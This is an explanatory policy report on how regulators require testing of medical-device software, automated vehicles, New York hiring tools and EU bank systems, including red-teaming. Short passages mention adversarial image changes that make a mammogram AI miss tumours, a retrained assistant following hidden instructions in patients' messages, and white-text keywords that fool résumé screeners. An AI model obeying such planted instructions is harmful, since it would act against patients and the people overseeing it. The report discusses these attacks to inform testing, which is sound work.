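FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (3 February 2026), which replaced a June 2025 version, lists the security tests that companies should consider submitting. It covers devices that contain software, even if they never connect to a network.

Additional legal duties apply to "cyber devices", which contain software, can connect to the internet and have features that could be vulnerable to cyber threats. FDA interprets the ability to connect so broadly that a USB port that technicians use only for servicing is enough. The mammogram tool receives images over a hospital's network, so it qualifies.

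| Kind of test | What it looks for | Example for the mammogram tool |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Security requirements | Whether the company built in each protection it specified | Only authorised staff can change the score at which the tool flags a mammogram |
| Threat mitigation | Whether the protections work against the attacks in the threat model | A forged software update can't reach every hospital at once |
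| Vulnerability testing | Known flaws, weak passwords, unsafe code and bad reactions to unexpected input | A corrupted image file doesn't crash the tool |
| Penetration testing | Weaknesses that a skilled person can find and exploit | A tester on the hospital network tries to change a patient's result |

Vulnerability testing includes fuzz testing, in which a program feeds the device large amounts of malformed data, and a search for vulnerability chains, in which an attacker combines several minor flaws into a serious one. It also includes software composition analysis, which identifies the ready-made components inside a program, since these can contain existing flaws.

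FDA wants a penetration test report to state the testers' technical expertise, whether they work for the company, and how independent they were of the developers. The report should also give the test's scope, duration, methods and findings. In some cases the company may need to hire a third party, and it should then submit that party's original report rather than its own summary. The company should also explain any decision to leave a problem unfixed or to postpone the fix. An OMB reviewer at a federal agency might not see any of this information.

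The list is less complete for attacks on the AI itself. An attacker who can alter mammograms might be able to make the tool miss a tumour, using changes too small for a radiologist to notice. The list includes "abuse or misuse cases", which could cover this attack, but a company could do all four kinds of test without trying it. FDA doesn't list red-teaming either.

### Do the security methods find different things?

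Doing all of this is expensive, so it would help if one good method could replace the rest. In *Do I really need all this work to find vulnerabilities?*, Elder, Zahan and colleagues (2022) tried four techniques on OpenMRS, an open-source medical records system with almost four million lines of code.

Two of the techniques were manual. In systematic penetration testing, testers wrote and ran 131 test cases based on an industry security standard. In exploratory penetration testing, they used their own knowledge and what they had just discovered to decide what to try next. The other two techniques were automated, and the researchers used two tools for each. Dynamic tools attacked the running program from outside, and static tools scanned its source code for suspicious patterns.

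| Technique | Vulnerabilities found | More severe | Found by no other technique | Found per hour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Systematic penetration testing | 37 | 32 | 11 | 0.69 |
| Exploratory penetration testing | 185 | 165 | 157 | 2.22 |
| Dynamic tools | 23 | 17 | 13 | 0.55 |
| Static tools | 823 | 142 | 822 | 1.17 |

Only 30 of the 1,033 vulnerabilities turned up with more than one technique. The static tools found by far the most, but they shared only one with the other three techniques, a server error page that revealed sensitive information. Scanning the code alone would have missed almost everything that the people and the dynamic tools found.

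Most of the static tools' findings were minor. Exploratory testers found the most severe vulnerabilities, including 119 of the 150 severe "injection" flaws, which let an attacker slip commands into a program through its ordinary inputs. For example, someone could type code into a patient intake form, and the system would run it when a staff member opened the record. Systematic testing found far fewer vulnerabilities, but they fell into nine of the ten categories on a standard list of web security risks, compared with seven for each of the other techniques.

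The totals partly reflect how many people took part. Sixty-two students did the exploratory testing, and a smaller team would have found less. The hourly figures are a fairer comparison, although they come from student teams who tested only part of the system. The project was also a lot of work. Between them, four graduate students spent eleven months on it full time and another twenty part time, on top of an undergraduate's help and the students' coursework. Automation also created work, since 2,597 of the 2,862 alerts from one dynamic tool were false.

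The finding that the techniques catch different vulnerabilities is more reliable than their ranking by speed. Elder and colleagues followed up an earlier study of three other medical records systems, which also found that each technique caught vulnerabilities the others missed. But in the earlier study the automated tools were much faster than people, with a dynamic tool finding 71 vulnerabilities an hour on one system. Elder and colleagues suspect that the earlier researchers counted every alert as a vulnerability. In their own study, there were about 34 correct dynamic alerts for each distinct vulnerability.

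This is good evidence for asking for several methods, as FDA does, though it comes from one program and from tools that the researchers began using in 2020. Even four techniques may have been too few. None of them found outdated or vulnerable third-party components, because the researchers had left out the tools designed to look for these. FDA's list includes such tools. A company that could afford only one of the four techniques would probably do best with skilled exploratory testers, but it should expect them to miss most of the vulnerabilities. The study involved no AI model, so it doesn't show which method is best at finding manipulated mammograms.

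### What FDA sees before sale and what it leaves to monitoring

The six questions have somewhat different answers for the two halves of the case.

| Question | Clinical accuracy | Security |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What triggers the duty to test? | An application to sell the device, or a change that needs a new application | The same, with extra legal duties for cyber devices |
| Which method does the rule name? | It depends on the device and what the company says it does | Four kinds of test, as recommendations |
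| How much testing is due? | Enough to support the application | No fixed minimum, but the company should report the scope and duration |
| Who tests? | The company, or researchers it works with | The company, or a third party where independence requires it |
| What counts as passing? | A reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness, sometimes with numerical targets | A reasonable assurance of cybersecurity, with no number |
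| Who checks? | FDA, before sale | FDA, before sale |

FDA can make "reasonable assurance" concrete for a particular device by setting performance targets in advance. Sánchez describes an AI system that looks for eye disease without a specialist checking its results. In a trial of 900 people with diabetes, the system met the targets FDA required, with a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7%. Such targets are possible because the system has one job with a checkable answer.

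Many devices reach the market through a route called 510(k), in which the company shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. FDA considers security in this comparison. It gives the example of alarm software for a nursing station that lacks the encryption to protect against a newly discovered threat. FDA may ask for more data, and if the data are inadequate, it would probably find that the software isn't equivalent to the older product, so the company couldn't sell it by that route. FDA's testing recommendations aren't binding, but the possibility of refusal gives companies a strong reason to follow them.

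FDA expects new weaknesses to appear after a device is sold. The maker of a cyber device must submit a plan for finding and fixing them, including a procedure for disclosing flaws that outsiders report. It must also provide a list of the device's software components, which makes it easier to tell whether a newly discovered flaw affects the device. By law, the maker must release security updates on a regular, justified schedule and fix the most dangerous flaws as soon as possible. FDA also recommends repeating the security tests at intervals that suit the risk, for example once a year.

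Clinical accuracy is harder to monitor than security. A hospital notices when a screen goes blank, but it may not learn for two years that the mammogram tool missed a cancer. According to Sánchez, the sepsis model's decline went unnoticed in routine use. FDA intends its draft AI guidance to cover deployment and maintenance as well as design, but a hospital can measure a tool's sensitivity only if it links the tool's old scores to later diagnoses. Devices that produce free text raise further problems because a written report can be wrong in many more ways than a yes-or-no answer. In an August discussion paper, FDA (2026) asked for views on how to evaluate devices with generative AI before sale and monitor them afterwards.

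Companies also retrain their models. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), which is final, covers changes that a company plans in advance. The company describes the changes and how it will test each one, and if FDA authorises the plan, the company can make them without a new application. Such a plan would not allow what the bank in the opening example could do, which was to use a new model without a new test.

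FDA's treatment of model changes is weaker on security. It gives an algorithm change that leaves the software's structure and connections the same as an example of a change unlikely to affect cybersecurity. If such a change needs an application, FDA recommends much less security documentation than for a new encryption method. That is sensible for a retrained mammogram tool that receives images only from the hospital's own machines, but it would be a mistake for an assistant that reads patients' messages and acts on them, because a new model may follow hidden instructions that the old one did not.

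## Automated vehicles need several kinds of test together

No single test can show that a driverless car will cope with whatever happens on the road. Governments have therefore agreed on an approach that combines several kinds of test with an audit of the manufacturer and reports from cars in use. They developed it at the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a United Nations body that sets common technical rules for vehicles.

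The approach applies to automated driving systems, which do all the steering, braking, accelerating and signalling while switched on. Each system has an operational design domain, meaning the conditions in which its maker intends it to drive, such as dry motorways in daylight or the streets of a single city. The domain is the closest thing a car has to a use case, and it determines which tests are relevant.

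| Part of the approach | What it adds | What it can miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Catalogue of traffic scenarios | A list of situations the car should handle, including rare ones | Situations that nobody has recorded or imagined |
| Simulation | Thousands of variations of each situation, quickly and without danger | Anything the simulator models badly |
| Track tests | Real brakes, tyres and sensors in a situation the testers control | Most variations, because every run takes time |
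| Tests on public roads | Real traffic, including events nobody planned | Rare events, and ones too dangerous to stage among the public |
| Audit of the maker's safety management | How the company finds hazards, checks updates and fixes problems | How the car actually drives |
| Reporting from vehicles in use | Problems that appear only over a very large number of trips | Nothing in principle, but it comes too late for the first victims |

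The catalogue comes first because the other tests use it. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (Op den Camp and de Gelder, 2025) lists three sources of scenarios: accident records, recordings of everyday driving and experts' knowledge. The number of possible scenarios is virtually infinite, and most databases cover only one region or country. European research projects are linking the databases so that a maker can search them together and see how well the results cover its car's domain. The maker should test common situations as well as difficult ones, since a car that handles emergencies well could still be bad at ordinary driving.

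### One car cuts in front of another

Suppose a driverless car is doing 25 metres per second (90 km/h) on a motorway when a car doing 15 metres per second moves into its lane. If the gap is small enough, nobody could avoid a crash, so the testers need to know which crashes to count as failures.

UN Regulation No. 157, an earlier rule for systems that keep a car in its lane, has a formula for this. It applies if the other car holds its speed and has been visibly moving sideways for at least 0.72 seconds. The automated car must then avoid a collision whenever the time to collision is more than v ÷ (2 × 6) + 0.35 seconds, where v is the difference in speed in metres per second. The formula assumes firm braking, at 6 metres per second squared, and a delay of 0.35 seconds before the brakes take effect. Here v is 10, so the limit is 1.18 seconds, or a gap of 11.8 metres. The car must avoid a collision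 if the gap is 12 metres, but not necessarily if it is 8.

The maker first simulates the cut-in ten thousand times, varying the gap, the speeds, the weather and the type of vehicle. In one run the gap is 13 metres, and the simulated car brakes with 1.5 metres to spare. The maker then repeats that run on a test track with a soft dummy car, and the real car has only half a metre to spare.

The simulated brakes turn out to respond a tenth of a second too early. When the cars are closing at 10 metres per second, the simulation therefore overstates the remaining distance between them by a metre. The error matters most for the 12-metre gap, which the car is required to handle. In the simulation the car avoids a collision by half a metre, but the real car would crash.

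The maker can correct the brake model, but it then needs to compare the simulator with new track runs, because agreement with the runs used to make the correction would prove little. It should also repeat the comparison on a wet surface and at other speeds. If the simulator is still wrong by up to 0.3 metres, the maker could require the car to have more than 0.3 metres to spare to pass a simulated run.

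Brakes are fairly easy to model, but cameras, radar and other drivers are harder. Op den Camp and de Gelder argue that test results have value as evidence only if the maker also validates the tools behind them, including sensor models, track equipment and the software that selects the scenarios. Regulators haven't settled how accurate these tools must be. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that catalogues the forum's documents, lists credibility levels, uncertainties and safety margins among the issues still open after a workshop on replacing physical tests with virtual ones in UN vehicle rules.

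On public roads, testers can't arrange for a stranger to cut in 12 metres ahead, so they have to drive until it happens. But they learn how often cut-ins happen and whether the car notices them early. They also learn whether it brakes hard for drivers who only drift towards the line, which could cause the car behind to hit it. The recordings can be added to the catalogue as new scenarios.

Estimating the risk also requires knowing how often cut-ins occur. For each scenario, Op den Camp and de Gelder multiply its frequency by the probability of a crash and by how bad the crash would be, then add up the results across the whole domain. Suppose road data show one dangerous cut-in every 10,000 kilometres, and the simulated car crashes in one of every 100,000 of them. The estimate is then one crash per billion kilometres. If the simulated crash probability is ten times too low, the estimated risk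 from these cut-ins will be too, however many simulations the maker runs.

### How many miles would prove it?

A simpler test is to let the cars drive and count the deaths. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, calculated how far the cars would have to drive. Human driving in the United States led to 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. At that rate, there would be about three deaths on average in 275 million miles, and the chance of no deaths would be only about 5%. So a fleet that drives 275 million miles without a death has shown, with 95% confidence, that its fatality rate is no higher than that of human drivers. The same reasoning works for any rare failure.

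A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Estimating the fatality rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles. Injuries are much more common than deaths, so the failure-free distance for injuries is only 3.9 million miles.

Driverless fleets are now big enough to supply good evidence about injuries. In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (2025), researchers at the robotaxi company Waymo compared its cars with human drivers in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. The data ran to January 2025 and covered only trips with nobody at the wheel. Waymo's cars were in 85% fewer crashes with a suspected serious injury or worse (95% confidence interval 39% to 99%) and 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. By September 2025, Waymo's published total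 had reached 127 million miles, with about 90% fewer serious-injury crashes.

The researchers work for Waymo, and human crash rates are hard to estimate because people don't report every minor collision. But these problems probably can't explain a gap this large, so it is reasonable to conclude that Waymo's cars injure fewer people than human drivers do on the streets where they operate.

The figures are much weaker evidence about deaths. Even with no deaths, 127 million miles could only rule out a rate above about 2.4 per 100 million miles, roughly double the human rate of 1.09. The fleet has kept growing since then, so distance may soon stop being the main obstacle, if it hasn't already. But the required 275 million miles have to be free of deaths, and in January 2025 a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and a person died. The Waymo did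 nothing wrong, but the human rate includes deaths regardless of blame, so leaving this one out would make the comparison unfair. Counting it raises the required distance to about 435 million miles.

The human figure is also a national average that includes fast rural roads, while Waymo's cars had mostly driven on city streets. None of the four cities has a snowy winter. Another company also can't use Waymo's record as evidence about its own cars.

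Even Waymo's record covers many versions of its software. *National and State-Level Approaches to Automated Vehicle Certification* (2026) argues that one-time approval does not suit cars whose software is continuously updated. Mileage has the same problem. If Waymo changes how its cars respond when another vehicle cuts in, the old miles are still relevant, but nobody can say exactly how much they show about the new version. A company launching its first driverless car has no such miles, so it needs another way to show that the car is safe enough.

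### The 2026 UN rules and the safety case

On 24 June 2026 the forum adopted two closely related sets of rules that require a safety case. This is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that approve each type of vehicle before it goes on sale. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 falls under a separate agreement, whose members include the United States.

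Neither regulation was legally binding everywhere by December 2026. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of Regulation No. 185 on 30 July. It counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of the countries in the agreement object within six months, so it can't take effect before the end of January 2027. The global regulation takes effect only through national law. According to *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), a notice from the US road safety agency, NHTSA, each country should begin the process of adopting all or part of the regulation, or explain in writing why it can't.

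Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026) reports that China is writing mandatory standards with more detailed technical requirements. In the United States, NHTSA is instead updating its voluntary guidance. The update may include a chapter on safety cases, and NHTSA is taking comments until July 2027.

Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that the rules prescribe no fixed test procedures. The maker must show that its system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, through a safety case made up of claims, arguments and evidence. For cut-ins, these might look like this:

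- **Claim:** the car avoids every cut-in collision that a competent and careful driver would avoid.
- **Argument:** the catalogue covers the cut-ins that occur in the car's domain, the car passed in simulation, and the simulator is accurate enough to trust.
- **Evidence:** the search of the scenario databases, the simulation results, and the comparison with the track runs.

A reviewer can challenge any step in this argument. If the catalogue contains no motorcycles, for example, ten thousand successful runs with cars don't support the claim.

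Some requirements are easier to prove than others, and Op den Camp and de Gelder give examples from Regulation No. 157. The regulation sets specific following distances, so the maker can submit a table of tests, each marked pass or fail. It also requires the system to cause no collisions that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable, so the maker must work out which collisions are foreseeable and which a good driver could have prevented. Another clause says that the system shall "aim" to keep the car stable in its lane so as not to confuse other road users. This clause sets no numerical limit, so the maker describes how the car behaves and the authority can make spot checks.

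The pass mark is the standard of a "competent and careful" driver, which isn't numerical either. In May 2026 the UK proposed guidance that the maker should explain how it determines and applies this standard (summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, 2026). The maker could compare the car with a model of a driver, or define good driving and check the car against that definition.

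The European Union has had its own rules for fully automated vehicles since 2022, and they also let the maker choose the number. *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426* (Ciuffo, Dona and colleagues, 2024) notes that the regulation gives one death per 10 million hours of operation only as an example. Showing that rate by driving alone would take about 30 million hours without a death. At 25 miles per hour, that is 750 million miles, nearly three times RAND's figure.

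On the six questions, the UN rules are unusually clear about which kinds of test are required and who checks them, but vague about how much testing is enough and what counts as passing. The University of Warwick's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026) quotes Professor Siddartha Khastgir, who calls the approach "use-case agnostic". That is true of the rules, but the tests still depend on the use, because each maker has to build its safety case around its own car's domain. A car with an excellent safety case for cut-ins could still accept a forged software update. Attacks fall mostly under a separate rule, UN Regulation No. 155 on cybersecurity.

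### The maker picks the evidence

The obvious objection is that the company that wants to sell the car also writes the argument for its safety. Suppose its car is bad at noticing motorcycles that cut in. The company could choose a catalogue with few motorcycles, or describe the problem in a way that makes it look minor. The omission might also be an honest mistake, since engineers won't test for a hazard they never thought of.

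Consumer Reports (2026), an American consumer organisation, warned NHTSA that safety cases could turn into "unreviewed self-attestations", and wanted someone independent to assess them. The risk is greatest in the United States, where makers certify their own vehicles and NHTSA mostly steps in after they are on the road.

Under the UN rules, an approval authority or another assessor reviews the safety case, audits the company's safety management, and can run its own confirmatory tests. According to a European Commission proposal, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), the assessor can choose scenarios based on the system's description and the claims in the safety case. An assessor who notices that motorcycles are missing could include one in a track test.

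Confirmatory tests have two weaknesses, though. The assessor may run them in simulation, and if it uses the maker's simulator, the simulator's mistakes can affect its results too. The maker may also have some room to dispute a failure. Under another proposal that GlobalAutoRegs summarises, the maker repeats a test that the car appears to have failed. It must develop a remedy if it gets the same result, but if it gets a different one, the two sides discuss the discrepancy and agree on what to do next.

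Reports from cars in use are harder to dispute, because the company doesn't choose what happens on the road. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) describes duties to monitor performance continuously and to fit each vehicle with a recorder for safety-relevant data. If the cars keep hitting motorcycles, the claim in the safety case is wrong, even if the simulations supported it. Consumer Reports wants companies to report miles driven, since nobody can judge a crash count without them. It also wants to know whether the car was outside its domain and whether a remote employee was helping.

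Regulators can look for warning signs before crashes happen. In October 2026, the European Commission presented research on such signs, including the distance to the car in front. GlobalAutoRegs reports that, on a dataset of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes, this distance separated crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883, where 0.5 would be guessing. If a fleet starts following other cars more closely after an update, the maker could investigate before anyone is hurt.

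Together, the audit and the reporting answer the objection fairly well. They work best against a company that is careless or overconfident. A company that hides problems can still get a car onto the road if the assessor lacks the time or skill to look in the right place, and the reports will reveal the problems only later.

The assessor's job may also get harder, because some newer cars use a single AI model for the whole task, from reading the camera images to deciding what to do. In an older design, if the car reacts late when another vehicle cuts in, an engineer can often trace the problem to one part of the software, such as vehicle detection. Japan told the forum's working group in October that with a single model it is difficult to see how the system reached a decision, to reproduce a failure or to find its cause after an accident. The group has not yet decided whether such cars need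 separate requirements.

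## Hiring tools in New York City are audited with one fixed calculation

New York City prescribes the calculation for auditing software that employers use to screen job applicants, whereas the UN rules let a carmaker decide how to show that its car is safe enough. The city's *Local Law 144 of 2021* forbids employers to use certain hiring and promotion tools unless an independent auditor has compared each tool's results across sexes and racial or ethnic groups within the past year. The city began enforcing the law in July 2023. According to *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of how employers responded, no jurisdiction had previously required bias audits of commercial software.

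### Which tools need an audit

The law applies to software that uses machine learning or similar techniques to produce a simple output, such as a score, a ranking or a recommendation to interview someone. It covers screening at any stage, but not searches for people who haven't applied yet.

The output must also "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. Under the city's rules, it does so only if the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions reached in other ways. Suppose two employers buy the same résumé-scoring program, and applicants can't see how either one weights the score. One gives the score 51% of the weight and a manager's reading of the résumé 49%, so it needs an audit. The other weights them equally and doesn't need one, as long as the score never overrules the manager.

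The auditor can't have helped develop, distribute or use the tool, and can't work for or have a financial interest in the employer or the vendor. The employer must publish a summary of the results on its website. At least ten business days before using the tool, it must also tell candidates who live in the city that it will use the tool and which qualifications the tool will assess. The notice must explain how to request a different selection process, but the employer doesn't have to offer one.

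The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for each later one. Each day of use counts as a separate violation, so the theoretical maximum is about $547,500 a year.

### How to calculate the impact ratio

For a tool that selects people, the auditor calculates each group's selection rate, the share of its applicants who move forward. A group's impact ratio is its selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If 50 of 100 applicants move forward in the group with the highest rate and 30 of 100 do in another group, the second group's impact ratio is 0.30 ÷ 0.50, or 0.60.

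The auditor does this calculation for sex, then race and ethnicity, then combinations of these, such as Asian women. The City of New York's worked example for a résumé screener contains 23 ratios.

Some tools only score applicants and leave the employer to choose the cutoff. For these, the auditor finds the median score of all applicants and calculates the share of each group that scored above it. In the city's example, a tool scores people for "culture fit". The ratio for Asian women is 0.33, because only 3 of 12 score above the median, compared with 12 of 16 Hispanic men. The ratio for women overall is 0.82, which looks fairly harmless and doesn't show this gap.

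The median is an odd cutoff, because few employers interview half of their applicants. In an invented case, 100 men and 100 women apply, and the employer interviews the 20 with the highest scores.

| Group | Above the median | Impact ratio in the audit | Interviewed | Impact ratio for interviews |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Men | 50 of 100 | 1.00 | 16 of 100 | 1.00 |
| Women | 50 of 100 | 1.00 | 4 of 100 | 0.25 |

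The audit would report perfect equality between men and women, although men are four times as likely to get an interview. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) analyzes every audit the team could find and recommends that auditors measure disparities at all points in the range of scores.

### The law has no pass mark

An employer whose tool has a ratio of 0.60 can publish the figure and keep using the tool. The law doesn't require any specific action in response to the results, according to *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a set of answers from the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), the city agency that enforces the law.

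People often compare the ratios with a federal guideline, the four-fifths rule. Federal agencies generally regard a selection rate below four-fifths (0.80) of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact, and a ratio of 0.60 would be well below that threshold. But the guideline is a rule of thumb that enforcement agencies use to decide where to look, and a ratio below 0.80 doesn't settle whether an employer has discriminated. Local Law 144 doesn't incorporate the guideline.

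The employer must still obey federal, state and city laws against discrimination, so a low ratio could matter in court. It is less certain how much it would matter to federal enforcers. Burrows (2026), in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, wrote that the Trump administration was attacking the legal protection against disparate impact, which covers hiring practices that create unfair barriers for particular groups. Burrows used to chair the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that handles job discrimination.

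### A random number generator would do well

The calculation compares groups with each other but doesn't measure whether the tool picks good employees. A program that chose applicants at random would get ratios close to 1 in a large enough sample. Consumer Reports' *New Research* mentions a reporter who answered an AI interview app's questions entirely in German and scored 6 out of 9 for competency in English. If the app gave everyone similarly inflated scores, its ratios would also be close to 1.

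Gerchick and colleagues found that some auditors produced fake scores with a random number function. Results calculated from these scores don't measure anything about the tool. The law normally requires data from real applicants, but it allows "test data" if there isn't enough, and DCWP sets no standard for test data. Only 16% of the audit reports used test data, while 75% used historical data.

Small groups are harder to audit. An auditor may leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, although the summary must still give the group's size and its selection or scoring rate. In the audits that *Null Compliance* examined, employers omitted 20% of the ratios for this reason, mostly those for Indigenous groups. Including them wouldn't help much, because a single selection can change a small group's ratio considerably. In the city's résumé example, the tool selected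 7 of 17 Native American women, for a ratio of 0.79. One more selection would have raised it to 0.90.

Many applicants also don't state their race or sex, and auditors aren't allowed to infer it. In the same example, the tool selected 170 of 390 Black applicants, for a ratio of 0.84, but it assessed another 250 people whose sex or race was unknown. Suppose all 250 were Black. If the tool rejected them all, the true selection rate for Black applicants would be 170 ÷ 640, or 27%, and the ratio would drop to 0.51. If it selected them all, Black applicants would have the highest selection rate, 66%, and the ratio for white applicants would drop from 1.00 to 0.79.

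Gerchick and colleagues did a similar calculation for real audits that disclosed how many people had missing data. In the worst case, where all of these people belong to one group, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. That case is unlikely. When the researchers instead assumed that these people had the same mix of backgrounds as everyone else, the figure fell to 28%, which is still a lot of uncertainty for ratios that employers publish to two decimal places.

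The required calculation leaves out age and disability. According to Consumer Reports, a tutoring company settled a lawsuit in which the EEOC alleged that the company's software rejected women over 55 and men over 60. An audit that sorted applicants only by sex and race would not have tested for age discrimination.

The audit doesn't cover cheating either. If applicants in every group hid keywords in white text at the same rate, and the trick worked equally well for all of them, the ratios would barely change, even though the employer would be hiring people for their skill at fooling the program. Discovering this would take an adversarial test, such as submitting weak résumés with and without the hidden words.

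### Anyone can check the arithmetic

Despite these faults, the fixed formula has an advantage over the free choice that OMB gives federal agencies, because readers can check the auditor's result by dividing one published rate by another. Gerchick and colleagues caught errors this way, including selection rates that didn't match the numbers of applicants and selections in the same table.

They also found that 54% of the audits contained at least one ratio above 1. The city's formula can't produce such a ratio, because it divides each group's rate by the highest group's rate. The errors arose mainly because auditors disagreed about which groups could serve as the comparison. Even a one-line formula needed more explanation than the city gave, but because the city required every audit to use the same formula, the researchers could spot the problem from the published numbers.

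The data behind the ratios are less comparable than the ratios themselves. An employer can rely on an audit that pools applicants from several companies, even if those companies were hiring for different jobs, as long as the employer contributes its own data or has never used the tool. Two employers could publish the same reassuring ratio while setting very different cut-off scores. Readers of an employer's website often can't tell how much of the data came from that employer.

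### Most employers published nothing

*Null Compliance* reports a search for audits by 155 Cornell University students in October and November 2023. The students checked the websites and job pages of 391 employers, drawn at random from a list made up largely of companies that hire Cornell graduates. They spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, about as long as a determined applicant might. They found 18 audits and 13 notices to candidates. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city at the time, 14 had posted an audit.

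The other 253 didn't necessarily break the law. Some may not have used such tools, and others may have used them in ways the rules don't cover. The students didn't submit applications, so they would also have missed notices employers sent by e-mail. An outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer needed one, a problem the researchers call "null compliance." When they wrote to the employers, 26 replied, and 23 of those said the law didn't apply to them.

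A longer search had similar results. Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours looking and by November 2024 had found 44 reports containing 116 audits. They found audits for only about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies, while an industry report estimated that more than 98% used applicant-tracking software. Much of that software may fall outside the law, but the gap is hard to explain unless many employers have either interpreted the law's definition very much in their own favor or ignored it. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) describes employers' discretion over whether the law covers them as "unfettered".

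The published audits may also be the more favorable ones. In *Null Compliance*, only 9 of 386 ratios were below 0.8. But auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, would fall below 0.8, and several had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. An employer's lawyers could reasonably advise this, since a fine may do less harm than giving evidence to someone who wants to sue. Gerchick and colleagues found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53% of their audits. This is compatible with the *Null Compliance* result because they counted audits rather than ratios, and an audit can contain more than twenty ratios.

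### What the State Comptroller found

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of DCWP's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that the Comptroller judged enforcement "ineffective". DCWP had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, but the Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems.

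DCWP relied mainly on complaints to find violations. It had told city legislators that it hadn't received a significant number of them and was taking an "education-first approach". When the Comptroller's staff tested the complaints system by calling the city's 311 hotline, 75% of their calls about hiring tools never reached DCWP. Timko and Schmidt add in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the hotline told one caller to complain to the employer. A low number of complaints was therefore poor evidence that employers were complying, especially since applicants who get no notice may not know there is anything to complain about.

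A fixed method makes audits easier to check, but the comparison of 32 companies shows that the checker still has to do the work. The potential problems included auditors' independence, the choice of data and missing information, so they weren't all about arithmetic. DCWP also hadn't used its own formal procedures or asked the city's technology office for help. All 32 companies had published an audit, so the comparison couldn't reveal anything about employers that hadn't.

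DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it had limited resources. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's thirteen recommendations in full and one in part, according to Timko and Schmidt, whose firm carries out audits under the law. It agreed to fix how it handled complaints, review audits more carefully and ask employers to demonstrate their tools. But it declined to research why complaints were so rare, set up a process for finding violations without a complaint, or fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller had identified.

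The agency has since gained a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who used to run consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a November warning to clients from the law firm WilmerHale, describes the agency's bigger budget, larger staff and new Research and Analytics Division. It includes algorithmic decision-making among Levine's early priorities and advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reported in October that his AI strategy emphasised enforcing existing laws.

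More staff should make it easier to check the audits that employers publish. To find the missing ones, investigators will have to ask employers how much weight they give a score. The refusal to look beyond complaints predates Levine, so he may take a different view. Gerchick and colleagues propose requiring employers to register an audit with the agency before they use a covered tool. That would help with late or hidden audits, but an employer that considers itself exempt still wouldn't register.

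The register would need to include the exemptions too. US agencies that reclassify a use as not high-impact must put their reasons in writing and publish a summary, but a New York employer can decide without telling anyone that the law doesn't cover its tool.

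## Large banks in the EU must undergo red-teaming

In EU banking, a public authority decides which institutions must undergo red-teaming, notifies them, and approves the main steps of the test. None of the rules for federal agencies, medical devices, cars or hiring tools describes red-teaming in nearly this much detail.

The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), a 2022 EU law on how financial firms protect their computer systems, has required large banks to undergo threat-led penetration testing since January 2025. This is a form of red-teaming in which the testers imitate particular attackers and can target a bank's employees as well as its computers.

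*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* contains the detailed rules. The European Commission modelled them on TIBER-EU, a framework that European central banks developed for such tests.

### Which institutions must test

The duty normally falls on banks that authorities have identified as systemically important, either globally or in their own country. It also covers clearing houses, securities depositories, the largest trading venues and insurers, and payment companies that handled more than 150 billion euros in each of the past two years.

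The authority can exempt an institution on this list if its importance and its technology risks don't justify a test. It can also require a test of an institution that isn't on the list. It considers how big the institution is, how easily others could replace its services, and how well it detects and responds to intrusions.

These institutions must test at least every three years, according to Springlex's copy of DORA, *Article 26 Advanced testing of ICT tools, systems and processes* (2022). The authority can ask an institution to test more or less often, depending on its risks.

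### From the notice to the attack

Suppose the bank with the refund assistant is systemically important and receives a notice. It appoints a control team, which manages the exercise and should be as small as possible. Normally, only the control team, the bank's top management, the authority and the outside firms involved may know about the test. The employees who defend the bank's systems, known as the blue team, find out after the attack has ended. The European Commission wants this secrecy because employees who expected an attack would be more alert than usual.

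If an analyst notices the intrusion and starts raising the alarm, the control team has to contain the response before someone, for example, shuts down the payments system. The team then proposes a way to continue the test in secret.

The bank also writes a scope document, which its top management and the authority must approve. The document lists every function the bank considers critical or important and explains why the test will include or omit it. For each included function, the bank names the supporting computer systems and sets preliminary "flags", the targets the testers will try to reach. One flag might be the ability to release a large payment.

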